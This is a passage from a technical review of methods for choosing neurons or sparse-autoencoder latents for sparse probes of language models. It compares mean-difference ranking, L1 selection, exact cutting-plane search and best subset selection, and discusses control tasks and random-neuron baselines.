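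Class imbalance makes the scores noisier. With 500 positive and 500 negative examples, the mean difference for a useless neuron has a standard error of 0.06 standard deviations. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, the standard error is 0.23. Among 131,072 useless neurons, the largest mean difference would typically be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. That is 0.28 standard deviations in the balanced sample but about one standard deviation in the unbalanced sample, which is large enough to look like a real signal.

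The F-statistic has another weakness when classes are unbalanced. Its pooled variance comes almost entirely from the larger class, so a neuron whose activations vary little on negatives but widely on the few positives can score too high.

### Why the method suits sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now probe the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE converts an activation vector *a* into a much longer vector *f* and then tries to reconstruct *a* from it:

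$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of *f* is a latent. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Researchers train for accurate reconstruction from only a few active latents, hoping that each latent will match one recognisable concept.

SAEs can have over 100,000 latents, which rules out most of the earlier methods. Selecting 16 of 131,072 latents by greedy search with retraining takes about 2.1 million fits, or 24 days at one second each. A Gaussian probe would need 8.6 billion variances and covariances per label, and a latent that is nearly always zero is far from Gaussian. Scoring every latent by its mean difference takes about 134 million additions for 1,024 examples.

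L1 selection is still possible at this size, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used it on SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. But the mean difference has become a common choice in tests of new SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses it on 35 classification tasks and *Shaped SAEs* (2026) on 36. Both average each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text, then train a logistic regression probe on the top few latents.

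### The 113-task protocol

The largest of these test suites comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they:

1. Run a language model on every prompt and record the residual stream at the last token.
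2. Convert these activations into SAE latents.
3. Compute each latent's raw mean difference on the training prompts and keep the *k* latents with the largest.
4. Train a logistic regression probe with an L1 penalty on those latents, choosing the strength of the penalty on validation data.
5. Measure AUROC on the test prompts.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents, and up to 1,024 training prompts per task. Kantamneni and colleagues set *k* to 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and to 128 for better performance.

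They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had ordinary ones. Their baselines were five methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. When they added SAE probes to the choices, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

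SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test prompts, they often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. Another of the eight latents with the largest mean differences for this task reached 0.92 on English validation prompts, even though its automatic description was about computer systems and engineering. A large mean difference therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent represents the concept.

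The result depends partly on how the probes combine tokens. In head-to-head comparisons, SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to use.

Poor selection could also explain some of the SAE probes' weakness. On almost every task, AUROC kept rising as *k* grew from 1 to 512, so the top 16 latents left out useful information. But even probes on 128 latents did no better than the baselines. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data with known features. Logistic regression on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The paper attributes this gap to a real limitation of current SAEs.

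### Conflicting results on toxicity

A second study from 2025 is more favourable to SAEs, but its results on selection are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) detected toxic text in five languages using Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared three inputs to a classifier: the model's activations at the last token, the 10 to 50 latents with the largest mean differences, and all the latents. When using all the latents, they summed each one over the text and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise.

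According to the paper, mean-difference selection "consistently lags behind" both alternatives, but the next paragraph reports that this method has a higher average F1 than the full set of latents, and less variation. The paper presents this as a contrast between peak and average performance. The full set reaches the highest scores, but its results vary widely, especially when a classifier trained on one language is tested on another.

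Another experiment, which varied the amount of training data, suggests the opposite. The full set scored 0.85 to 0.90, the activations 0.80 to 0.85 and the selected latents 0.75 to 0.80. These figures may cover a different mix of conditions from the earlier averages. The safest conclusion is that a few dozen latents are enough for a fairly good classifier but lose some information when the training and test languages match.

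Neither experiment isolates the effect of the selection rule, because the selected set also has fewer latents than the full set. The conversion to zeros and ones is another difference. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a conversion made their SAE probes worse on their own tasks, though they took each latent's maximum over the text instead of its sum.

### Neurons against transcoders

Two papers from October 2026 use the 113 tasks to compare different sets of units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compare an MLP layer's neurons with the latents of a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. They count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and rank the units by raw mean difference, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

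The neurons did at least as well in all eight models. With one unit per probe, their average advantage in AUROC ranged from 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 for Gemma 2 2B. The advantage depends on the set-up, and a second table puts it at 0.040 for the same Llama model. The gap narrows with more units. In the second table, neurons score 0.877 against 0.849 for Gemma 3 4B with one unit, and 0.919 against 0.907 with 16. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates the results for both kinds of unit.

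Transcoders did better at detecting particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 more phrases, selecting units by attribution instead of mean difference. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons still had a high average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder latents and none of the neurons. Evidently, a probe can detect a phrase using a neuron that responds mainly to something else.

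Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than researchers commonly assume, but that transcoders have an advantage for very specific concepts. The probing scores alone support only the conclusion about neurons.

### Sparse coding against SAEs

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different latents. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ConSDL, a method that has no encoder and uses optimisation to find the best sparse combination of latents for each activation vector. On average, this made the learned latents and their activations more consistent between training runs than those of six kinds of SAE.

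Choi and colleagues used sparse probing to check whether the gain in consistency had made the latents less informative, and concluded that ConSDL preserves probing performance. For Pythia-160M, ConSDL's average AUROC on the 113 tasks was 0.73 with one latent, equal to the best SAEs, and 0.78 with five, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs. For GPT-2 Small, it was within 0.01 of the best in both cases. These language model results support the conclusion, but for DINOv2, one of the two vision models, ConSDL's area under the precision–recall curve with five latents was 0.50, compared with 0.54 for the best SAE.

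Choi and colleagues also changed the selection rule by dividing each latent's activations by their average when it fires, before computing mean differences. If a latent always has the same value when it fires, its score is the share of positive examples on which it fires minus the share of negative examples on which it fires. The table applies three rules to made-up latents of this kind, with equally many positive and negative examples.

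| Fires on positives | Fires on negatives | Value when active | Raw difference | Difference after Choi and colleagues' rescaling | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.24 | 0.925 |
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
| 5% | 0% | 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.525 |

Each rule ranks the latents differently. The raw difference ranks the best latent last. The rescaled difference gives the same order as AUROC, as it always does for latents with a single active value. Real latents vary in strength when active, so the match would be less exact.

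### Does the choice of rule change the comparison?

The choice of rule could change close comparisons. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, changing the rule while keeping the same neurons changed the average F1 by up to about 0.02. In the language tests by Choi and colleagues, five of the six SAEs were within 0.03 of one another in AUROC. F1 and AUROC are not interchangeable, but the effect of the rule looks similar in size to the gaps between SAEs.

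The rule can also put some dictionaries at a disadvantage. MP-SAE, the sixth SAE, had the lowest scores in the language tests and many duplicate latents. With five latents, a ranking by separate scores may have chosen several copies of one latent. Duplicates can't fully explain the low scores, because MP-SAE also scored lowest with a single latent.

Chanin and colleagues describe two other ways a dictionary can divide a concept. In feature splitting, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Both have a sizeable mean difference for "starts with L", so scoring each latent separately can find them. In feature absorption, a latent for "starts with S" fires on most such words but not on "short", because a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent fires on so few words starting with S that its mean difference may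 be too small for it to be selected. A probe on the top few latents would then miss "short", even though the dictionary contains the information.

The advantage of neurons over transcoders in Gemma 2 2B is large and consistent, so it is less likely to depend on the scoring rule than the near-ties between SAEs are. But raw differences favour units with large activations, which may help neurons and transcoder latents to different degrees. Rerunning the comparison with standardised activations would test this without training any new dictionaries.

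*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much a ranking can matter. It excludes from the ranking latents that align with the direction in which activations vary most. This removes less than 4% of the active latents and leaves the SAE unchanged. In GPT-2, 77.5% of the 50 most important remaining latents recurred across training runs, about as many as when the researchers retrained the SAE without that direction. Removing a single one of these 50 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

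## Exact search and a timed comparison of selection methods

Greedy search, L1 penalties and single-neuron scores can all miss the best subset without any sign of it. An exact solver can prove that no other subset of the neurons it searches has a lower training loss, often after fitting probes to only a small share of those subsets. Gurnee and colleagues call this approach optimal sparse probing. It uses the solver from *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017).

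### How a solver proves that a subset is the best

The method gives each neuron *j* a variable *z*<sub>j</sub>, which is 1 if the probe may use the neuron and 0 if it may not. At most *k* of these variables can be 1. For each choice of *z*, let *c*(*z*) be the lowest training loss that a linear probe can reach, including an L2 penalty on its weights:

$$c(z)=\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_{n}\ell\Big(y_n,\; b+\sum_{j:\,z_j=1} w_j h_j^{(n)}\Big)+\lambda\sum_{j:\,z_j=1} w_j^2$$

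The loss ℓ has to be convex, which means that its curve never falls below any of its tangents. The usual loss for a linear probe meets this condition. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys proved that *c* can be extended to fractional values of *z* in a way that makes it convex too. A probe fitted to one subset *z* therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset *z′*:

$$c(z')\;\ge\;c(z)+\sum_j g_j\,(z'_j-z_j),\qquad g_j=-\frac{1}{4\lambda}\Big(\sum_n \alpha_n h_j^{(n)}\Big)^2$$

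Here α<sub>n</sub> is the slope of the loss for word *n*. For a logistic regression probe, it is the probe's error with the sign reversed. The slope *g*<sub>j</sub> is therefore steepest for neurons whose activations correlate with the probe's errors. Orthogonal matching pursuit also selects neurons by this correlation.

Each of these bounds is called a cutting plane. The search works as follows:

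1. Fit a probe to one subset, which gives its actual loss and a first cutting plane.
2. Find the subset with the lowest bound, taking the highest cutting plane at each subset as its bound.
3. Fit a probe to that subset and add its cutting plane to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lowest bound equals the best loss found so far.

The cutting planes are linear in *z*, so standard integer-programming software can solve step 2 without listing every subset. It splits the subsets into groups, such as those with neuron 5 and those without it, and discards groups whose bounds are too high.

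Suppose we want to find the best pair among neurons A, B and C from the greedy selection example and a useless neuron D. A carries the label with a lot of noise, B carries only A's noise, and C carries the label with moderate noise. The loss is the average squared error plus 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights. The table shows the lower bound on each pair's loss as the search goes on, with the losses of fitted pairs in bold.

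| Pair | After fitting A and C | After fitting B and C | After fitting A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.149 | 0.149 | **0.494** |
| A and C | **0.529** | **0.529** | **0.529** |
| A and D | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.593 |
| B and C | 0.093 | **0.600** | **0.600** |
| B and D | 0.156 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| C and D | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Lowest bound | 0.093 | 0.149 | 0.494 |
| Best loss found | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.494 |

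The search starts with A and C, the pair that greedy selection returns. The first cutting plane rules out A with D and C with D by showing that neither pair can have a loss below 0.529. The search tries B and C next because they have the lowest bound. Their loss is higher than the bound suggested, but their cutting plane rules out B with D. Only A and B are left, and their loss of 0.494 is below the bounds of all the other pairs. This proves that A and B are the best pair, and the search had to fit only three of the six pairs to find them.

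### What the proof leaves out

The proof holds only for the strength of L2 penalty used. If the penalty's coefficient in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the loss would be 0.588 for A and C and 0.646 for A and B. The solver would then prove that A and C are the best pair for that penalty, although A and B are far better without one. A strong L1 penalty has the same effect.

A weak penalty makes the search slower. The slopes contain a factor of 1/λ, so the cutting planes become steeper as λ shrinks. With a coefficient of 0.1, the first cutting plane would give A and B a lower bound of −1.57, which is useless because the loss can't be negative. With hundreds of neurons, the solver may have to fit many probes before such loose bounds rise to the best loss. Gurnee and colleagues note that they often had to set the L2 penalty fairly high to speed up the search.

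They also used different losses for the search and the final probe. The solver trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. They then trained a logistic regression probe on the selected neurons and measured its F1. The best subset for the support vector machine's loss is not necessarily the best for the logistic regression loss or for F1.

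The proof also doesn't apply to held-out words or to neurons that the solver never considered. Gurnee and colleagues gave the solver only the 50 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences, which would probably exclude a partner like B.

Exact search also can't help much when a property is spread over many neurons, because proving that a set of eight neurons is the best of its size is of little use if all sets that small perform poorly. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, small subsets did poorly, and performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer.

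The solver can work very well when the property depends on only a few variables and there is enough data. On synthetic data, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys found that it recovered exactly the right variables given enough examples. With fewer examples, it was slow and chose wrong variables. L1 selection also found the right variables, but kept adding wrong ones even as the data grew. On gene activity data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the solver selected 50 of 14,858 genes with logistic regression and 30 with a support vector machine. L1 selection selected 171, with similar accuracy.

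### The timed comparison

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of selecting neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 yes-or-no features of text, such as whether a word is a verb, whether a document is in French and whether a name belongs to a politician. For each feature and layer, they selected one to eight neurons and trained a logistic regression probe on them. The table gives the average F1 on test data, using the best layer for each model and feature.

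| Method | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| L1 | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

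All five selection methods did far better than random neurons and differed little from each other. With one neuron, the mean difference and the F-statistic were slightly ahead. Exact search had the highest average from two to five neurons, and L1 selection from six to eight. Mutual information took over 100 times as long as the mean difference and was slightly worse at every size.

L1 selection did worst of the five methods when selecting a single neuron, probably because its weights come from a probe trained on many neurons. For larger subsets, it probably benefits from avoiding neurons that are near-copies of each other.

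The exact solver was at a disadvantage because it searched only 50 neurons per layer, while the other methods could choose from the 1,024 with the largest mean differences. In Pythia 6.9B, 50 is about 0.3% of the 16,384 neurons in each MLP layer. The researchers also stopped the solver after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached, especially for larger subsets. In those cases it returned the best subset it had found, without proving it was optimal.

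This makes it hard to explain why L1 selection did better with eight neurons. The solver may have run out of time, the best neurons may not have been among its 50 candidates, or the strong L2 penalty may have led it to choose a worse subset. Running L1 selection on the same 50 neurons would test the second explanation.

The random neurons are also a stronger baseline than they sound, because they presumably came from the same 1,024 neurons. Those are half of each layer in Pythia 70M but the top sixteenth in Pythia 6.9B. Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates all the results too, since a model with 32 layers gives each method 32 chances to score well by luck.

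Greedy selection with retraining is missing from the comparison. Its running time can be roughly estimated from the time for random neurons, nearly all of which must go into fitting probes. Gurnee and colleagues don't specify whether the times cover one subset size or all eight, so each fit took between 0.03 and 0.26 seconds. Greedy selection of eight neurons from 1,024 takes 8,164 fits, or 4 to 35 minutes at these speeds. From the 50 neurons that the exact solver used, it takes 372 fits, or 12 to 96 seconds. Greedy selection could therefore have run on those 50 neurons in about as much time as exact search.

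These differences in running time add up in a large study. The seven Pythia models have 146 layers in total, so testing 100 features in every layer requires 14,600 searches. That would take about 70 minutes with the mean difference, 32 hours with L1 selection and nine days with exact search.

### Brute force on small dictionaries

A more direct way to judge a fast method is to compare it with exhaustive search on a problem small enough to allow it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They trained small SAEs on two-dimensional synthetic data, in which each concept was a cluster of points, and compared brute-force search with forward selection, matching pursuit and ranking latents by their individual F1.

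Zhang and colleagues used a set of latents as a detector instead of a linear probe. The detector responds only when all the latents are active, so the region it detects is the intersection of the regions where each latent fires. It has no weights to train, and scoring a subset only requires counting the points in the intersection. But there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight latents from 64, so they used brute force only for smaller dictionaries.

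The simple ranking reached almost the same best F1 as brute force, but needed more latents. Zhang and colleagues also tested larger SAEs on photographs and Yelp reviews, where they compared the ranking with other fast methods instead of brute force. For standard SAEs, the ranking needed the fewest latents to reach a similar F1. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, sparse logistic regression needed fewer latents, but the ranking generally reached the highest F1. They conclude that the ranking is close to optimal, though they compared it with a known optimum only in the synthetic experiments.

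The ranking can still fail badly in individual cases. In one SAE, the best set of three latents that Zhang and colleagues found included latent 0, which scores poorly alone because it responds to many points outside the concept. The ranking instead selected latent 14, which scored well alone but had almost no overlap with the concept once combined with the other two. Latent 0, like neuron B, is useful only in combination. Zhang and colleagues warn that forward selection and matching pursuit can make similar mistakes.

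Adding a latent to an intersection can also lower F1 in a way that a linear probe would avoid. For one concept surrounded by others, a single latent had an F1 of 0.41 and a set of four reached 0.85. Adding a fifth latent reduced F1 to 0.09, because the fifth was inactive for most of the concept. A linear probe could have given that latent a weight of zero. It could also give a negative weight to a latent that fires on the wrong examples, which an intersection can't do. The ranking's near-optimal results are therefore only weak evidence about subsets for linear probes.

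### Best subset, forward selection and the lasso

In linear regression, statisticians call exact search "best subset selection". For decades, most of them considered it impractical beyond about 30 variables. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) argued that this belief was out of date. They estimated that better software and hardware had made integer programming about 200 billion times faster since the early 1990s. Their integer programming method solved problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of examples to proven optimality in minutes. In their simulations, it predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection, the regression version of greedy forward selection.

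Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the simulations with more noise. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the rest. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model explains only half the target's variance. The earlier simulations used ratios of about 2 to 10, which Hastie and colleagues considered unusually high for real data. They tested ratios from 0.05 to 6.

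The table shows the average time to compute subsets over a full range of sizes, up to 50. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio above which best subset selection predicted better than the lasso in a typical case with moderately correlated variables.

| Examples | Variables | Best subset | Forward stepwise | Lasso | Best subset wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 1.22 |
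| 500 | 100 | 120 minutes | 0.82 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 126 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 0.011 seconds | no clear advantage |
| 100 | 1,000 | 144 minutes | 0.28 seconds | 0.019 seconds | no clear advantage |

A ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a best possible *R*² of 0.55, and a ratio of 0.42 to 0.30. With 1,000 variables, best subset selection might have done better if Hastie and colleagues hadn't stopped the solver after three minutes for each subset size. The solver proved an average of 17.55 of the 50 subsets optimal with 100 variables, but only 1.61 with 1,000, including the trivial one-variable subset. Some of the unproven subsets may also have been optimal, because the solver often finds the best subset long before it can prove that it is the best.

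The subset that scores best on the training data can do worse than another subset on new data, because the search also rewards fitting the noise. With 100 examples and 1,000 useless variables, the best single variable would typically appear to explain about 11% of the variance in the training data. On new data, its predictions would have about 11% more squared error than always predicting the average. The search would often choose it over a variable that really explained 5% of the variance. The more subsets a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that fits the training data well by chance.

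The lasso reduces the error from useless variables by shrinking the weights. If it halved the weight of the useless variable, the increase in error would fall from 11% to about 3%. When the signal is strong, however, shrinkage makes the weights of real variables too small. The lasso then needs a weaker penalty to predict well, so it selects more useless variables.

The relaxed lasso uses the lasso to select variables, then averages the lasso's weights with weights refitted without a penalty, in proportions tuned on validation data. Hastie and colleagues found that it matched or beat the other methods in nearly all their simulations. Selecting neurons with an L1 penalty and then retraining the probe is similar to a relaxed lasso that uses only the refitted weights.

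*Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) explains that plain best subset selection was not designed for very noisy data, and proposes a version that also penalises the weights. The L2 term in optimal sparse probing should help with noisy data in the same way, as well as speeding up the proof.

Forward stepwise and best subset selection performed about equally well throughout the simulations by Hastie and colleagues. Forward stepwise did much worse in the earlier study because the researchers chose its subset size with a formula based on the training fit. The gap disappeared when the size was chosen using separate validation data, as it was for the other methods.

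This is encouraging for greedy neuron selection, but the simulations included no pair like A and B. All the real variables had positive weights, and no two variables were negatively correlated, so every useful variable also correlated with the target by itself. Such data is easy for greedy selection. Exact search could have a much larger advantage in a layer where some neurons are useful only for cancelling noise in others.

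The better selection method for a probing experiment depends on the property being probed. Features that a few neurons predict with an F1 of 0.9, using thousands of training words, resemble the low-noise cases in which best subset and forward selection do well. Hallucination on NQ-Open, which nine or fewer neurons predicted only weakly in Gemma 3 4B, is closer to the noisy cases that favour L1 selection. But the simulations measured prediction error in linear regression, so the exact crossover points don't apply to classifiers.

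Researchers could speed up greedy search for probes by using forward stepwise selection with linear regression, which can reuse earlier calculations at each step instead of fitting every candidate from scratch. For example, they could code past tense as 1 and present tense as −1 and use tense as the regression target. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 neurons on 17,488 training words would then take about 2 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 33 trillion in the earlier estimate for retraining logistic regression probes. They would still need to train a logistic regression probe on the final subset to get good probabilities.

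### A fast filter before a costly search

Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast heuristic to find promising layers and neurons, then an exact solver to improve and check the selection. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) similarly suggests using the lasso or elastic net to reduce the number of variables before subset selection.

The filter leaves far fewer subsets to search. There are about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways to choose eight neurons from 1,024, but only 186 billion from 100 and 537 million from 50. Hastie and colleagues report one run in which a solver found the best eight of 100 variables in about three minutes, although most problems of that size took an hour or more.

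The choice of filter matters because the second stage can't recover a neuron that the first has discarded. The mean difference is the fastest filter, but an L1 or elastic-net probe is more likely to keep both A and B. For a layer of 16,384 neurons, a sensible approach would be to keep a few thousand by mean difference, reduce these to 100 with an elastic-net probe, and run the exact solver on those 100. A researcher who suspects that partners like B matter could skip the mean-difference step, but would then have to train one much larger probe.

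The solver's slopes can help check the filter. Once the solver has chosen a subset, the researcher can compute *g*<sub>j</sub> for every neuron in the layer, including the discarded ones. Suppose the filter had removed B, and the solver had returned A and C. B's slope would be −0.44 and D's would be zero, so the researcher would know to put B back and run the search again. The researcher would miss B if the chosen subset did not include A, because B would then have nothing to cancel.

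Exact search can also be useful even if it doesn't finish. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder point out that a solver gives a lower bound on the loss even when it stops early. If greedy selection finds a subset with a loss of 0.300 and the solver's bound has reached 0.294, no subset of the same size from the filtered neurons can lower the loss by more than 2%. The researcher can keep the greedy subset without waiting hours for a complete proof.

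## Testing whether the selected neurons are good

An exact solver can prove that a subset has the lowest training loss, but most selection methods come with no proof of any kind. Researchers usually judge them by training a probe on the selected neurons and measuring its accuracy, which depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov point out that earlier studies ranked neurons with one kind of probe and then evaluated the ranking with the same kind. A strong classifier could therefore make a bad ranking look good, as in these invented results:

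| Classifier | Accuracy with ranking 1 | Accuracy with ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 85% | 88% |
| Linear | 76% | 80% |

Ranking 2 gives higher accuracy than ranking 1 with either classifier. But if one study used ranking 1 with the Gaussian classifier and another used ranking 2 with the linear classifier, the first would report 85% accuracy and the second 80%, so ranking 1 would seem better.

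### Crossing classifiers with rankings

Antverg and Belinkov gave the same neurons to different classifiers to separate the two effects. They studied layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT in nine languages, with 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, because not every language marks every attribute.

For each combination, they ranked the 768 neurons in three ways, using the greedy ranking from the Gaussian probe, the average size of a linear probe's weights, and Probeless, which uses the differences between label averages. They also reversed each ranking, which puts the supposedly worst neurons at the top, and added a random one. They then trained a Gaussian and a linear classifier on up to 150 of the top neurons from each of the seven rankings.

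In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat all the reversed ones. The rankings therefore contain information about which neurons are useful. In the other combinations, the classifier could matter more than the ranking. For part of speech in Hindi (layer 12), the Gaussian classifier eventually did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own ranking. For animacy in Russian (layer 2), the Gaussian classifier modelled the activations so badly that the linear classifier did better even with random or reversed rankings.

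Antverg and Belinkov found these three patterns by clustering the accuracy curves. They chose the number of clusters, so the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but a single case like Hindi is enough to show that high accuracy doesn't imply a good ranking.

Using the same classifier for all rankings makes the comparison fairer. With few neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. This makes sense because greedy search tests each neuron as part of a small set, whereas the linear ranking uses weights from a probe on all 768 neurons. With more neurons, the linear classifier did better with its own ranking. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the weaknesses of the Gaussian method described earlier, its greedy search and its assumption that activations are Gaussian.

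The results for 150 neurons show why it is useful to test every pairing of classifier and ranking. The Gaussian classifier was significantly better than the linear one with five of the seven rankings. But the linear classifier did better when each used its own ranking, probably because its ranking was better for subsets of that size.

### Memorised words

A probe can also score well by memorising words. If it can identify the word "the" from its vector, and has learned that "the" is a determiner, it will label every later "the" correctly without using anything the network encodes about parts of speech.

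Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

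The table gives their results in percent for English parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise far more.

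Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity in all 156 combinations. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear classifier was always more selective than the Gaussian one, under every ranking. They conclude that the Gaussian classifier tends to memorise. Most of the part-of-speech combinations follow the Hindi pattern, and memorising is especially helpful for part of speech because pronouns, determiners and similar words form small, fixed groups. The extra accuracy in these cases is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons are good.

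Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised words, but doesn't prove that it did. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A more direct test is to evaluate the probe only on words missing from the training data, where memorised tags can't help.

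Selectivity remains a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it but describes the control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. This could easily be misread as giving each occurrence of a word its own random label. No probe could predict such labels in held-out text, so even a probe that memorised heavily would look selective.

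Memorisation can also affect which neurons look best. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there. Similarly, a neuron that responds mainly to the word "was" could improve a tense probe without encoding tense in general.

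### Random neurons as a control

A high score means little unless we know how well other neurons would do. Fan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect individual parts of speech from BERT's neurons. They used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so chance is 50%. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. IoU (intersection over union) ranks each neuron by how much the words that strongly activate it overlap with the words in the category.

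| Selection method | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81 | 86 | 89 | 92 |
| IoU | 91 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Probeless | 92 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| L1 weights | 93 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| L2 weights | 95 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

Reporting only that 100 selected neurons reach 96% would be misleading, because 100 random neurons reach 92%. Random selection needs 100 neurons to match Probeless with 30.

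L2 selection's lead over random neurons shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6, partly because scores near 100% have less room to improve. In both cases, the selected neurons produce about a quarter as many errors as the random ones. Fan and colleagues see the high scores from random neurons as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. Redundancy among neurons would produce the same pattern, since a large random set is likely to include some neurons that carry the information.

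Selection matters less for predicting hallucinations. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether language models would give false answers to medical questions. It used the activations in one layer at the end of the prompt and ranked neurons by individual AUROC. The selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and random sets did about as well at around 300. The table gives the AUROC in each model's best layer.

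| Model | All neurons in the layer | 500 random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Even probes on randomly chosen neurons outperform a probe on the full layer, so matching the full layer is a poor test of selection. The full-layer probe uses all 11,008 or 14,336 neurons and probably overfits the roughly 21,000 examples.

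*NeuroActiSep* found a similar pattern on general questions. For each set size from 4 to 256, the researchers drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. The table shows the sizes at which the selected neurons beat the random average.

| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | all sizes | up to 64 |
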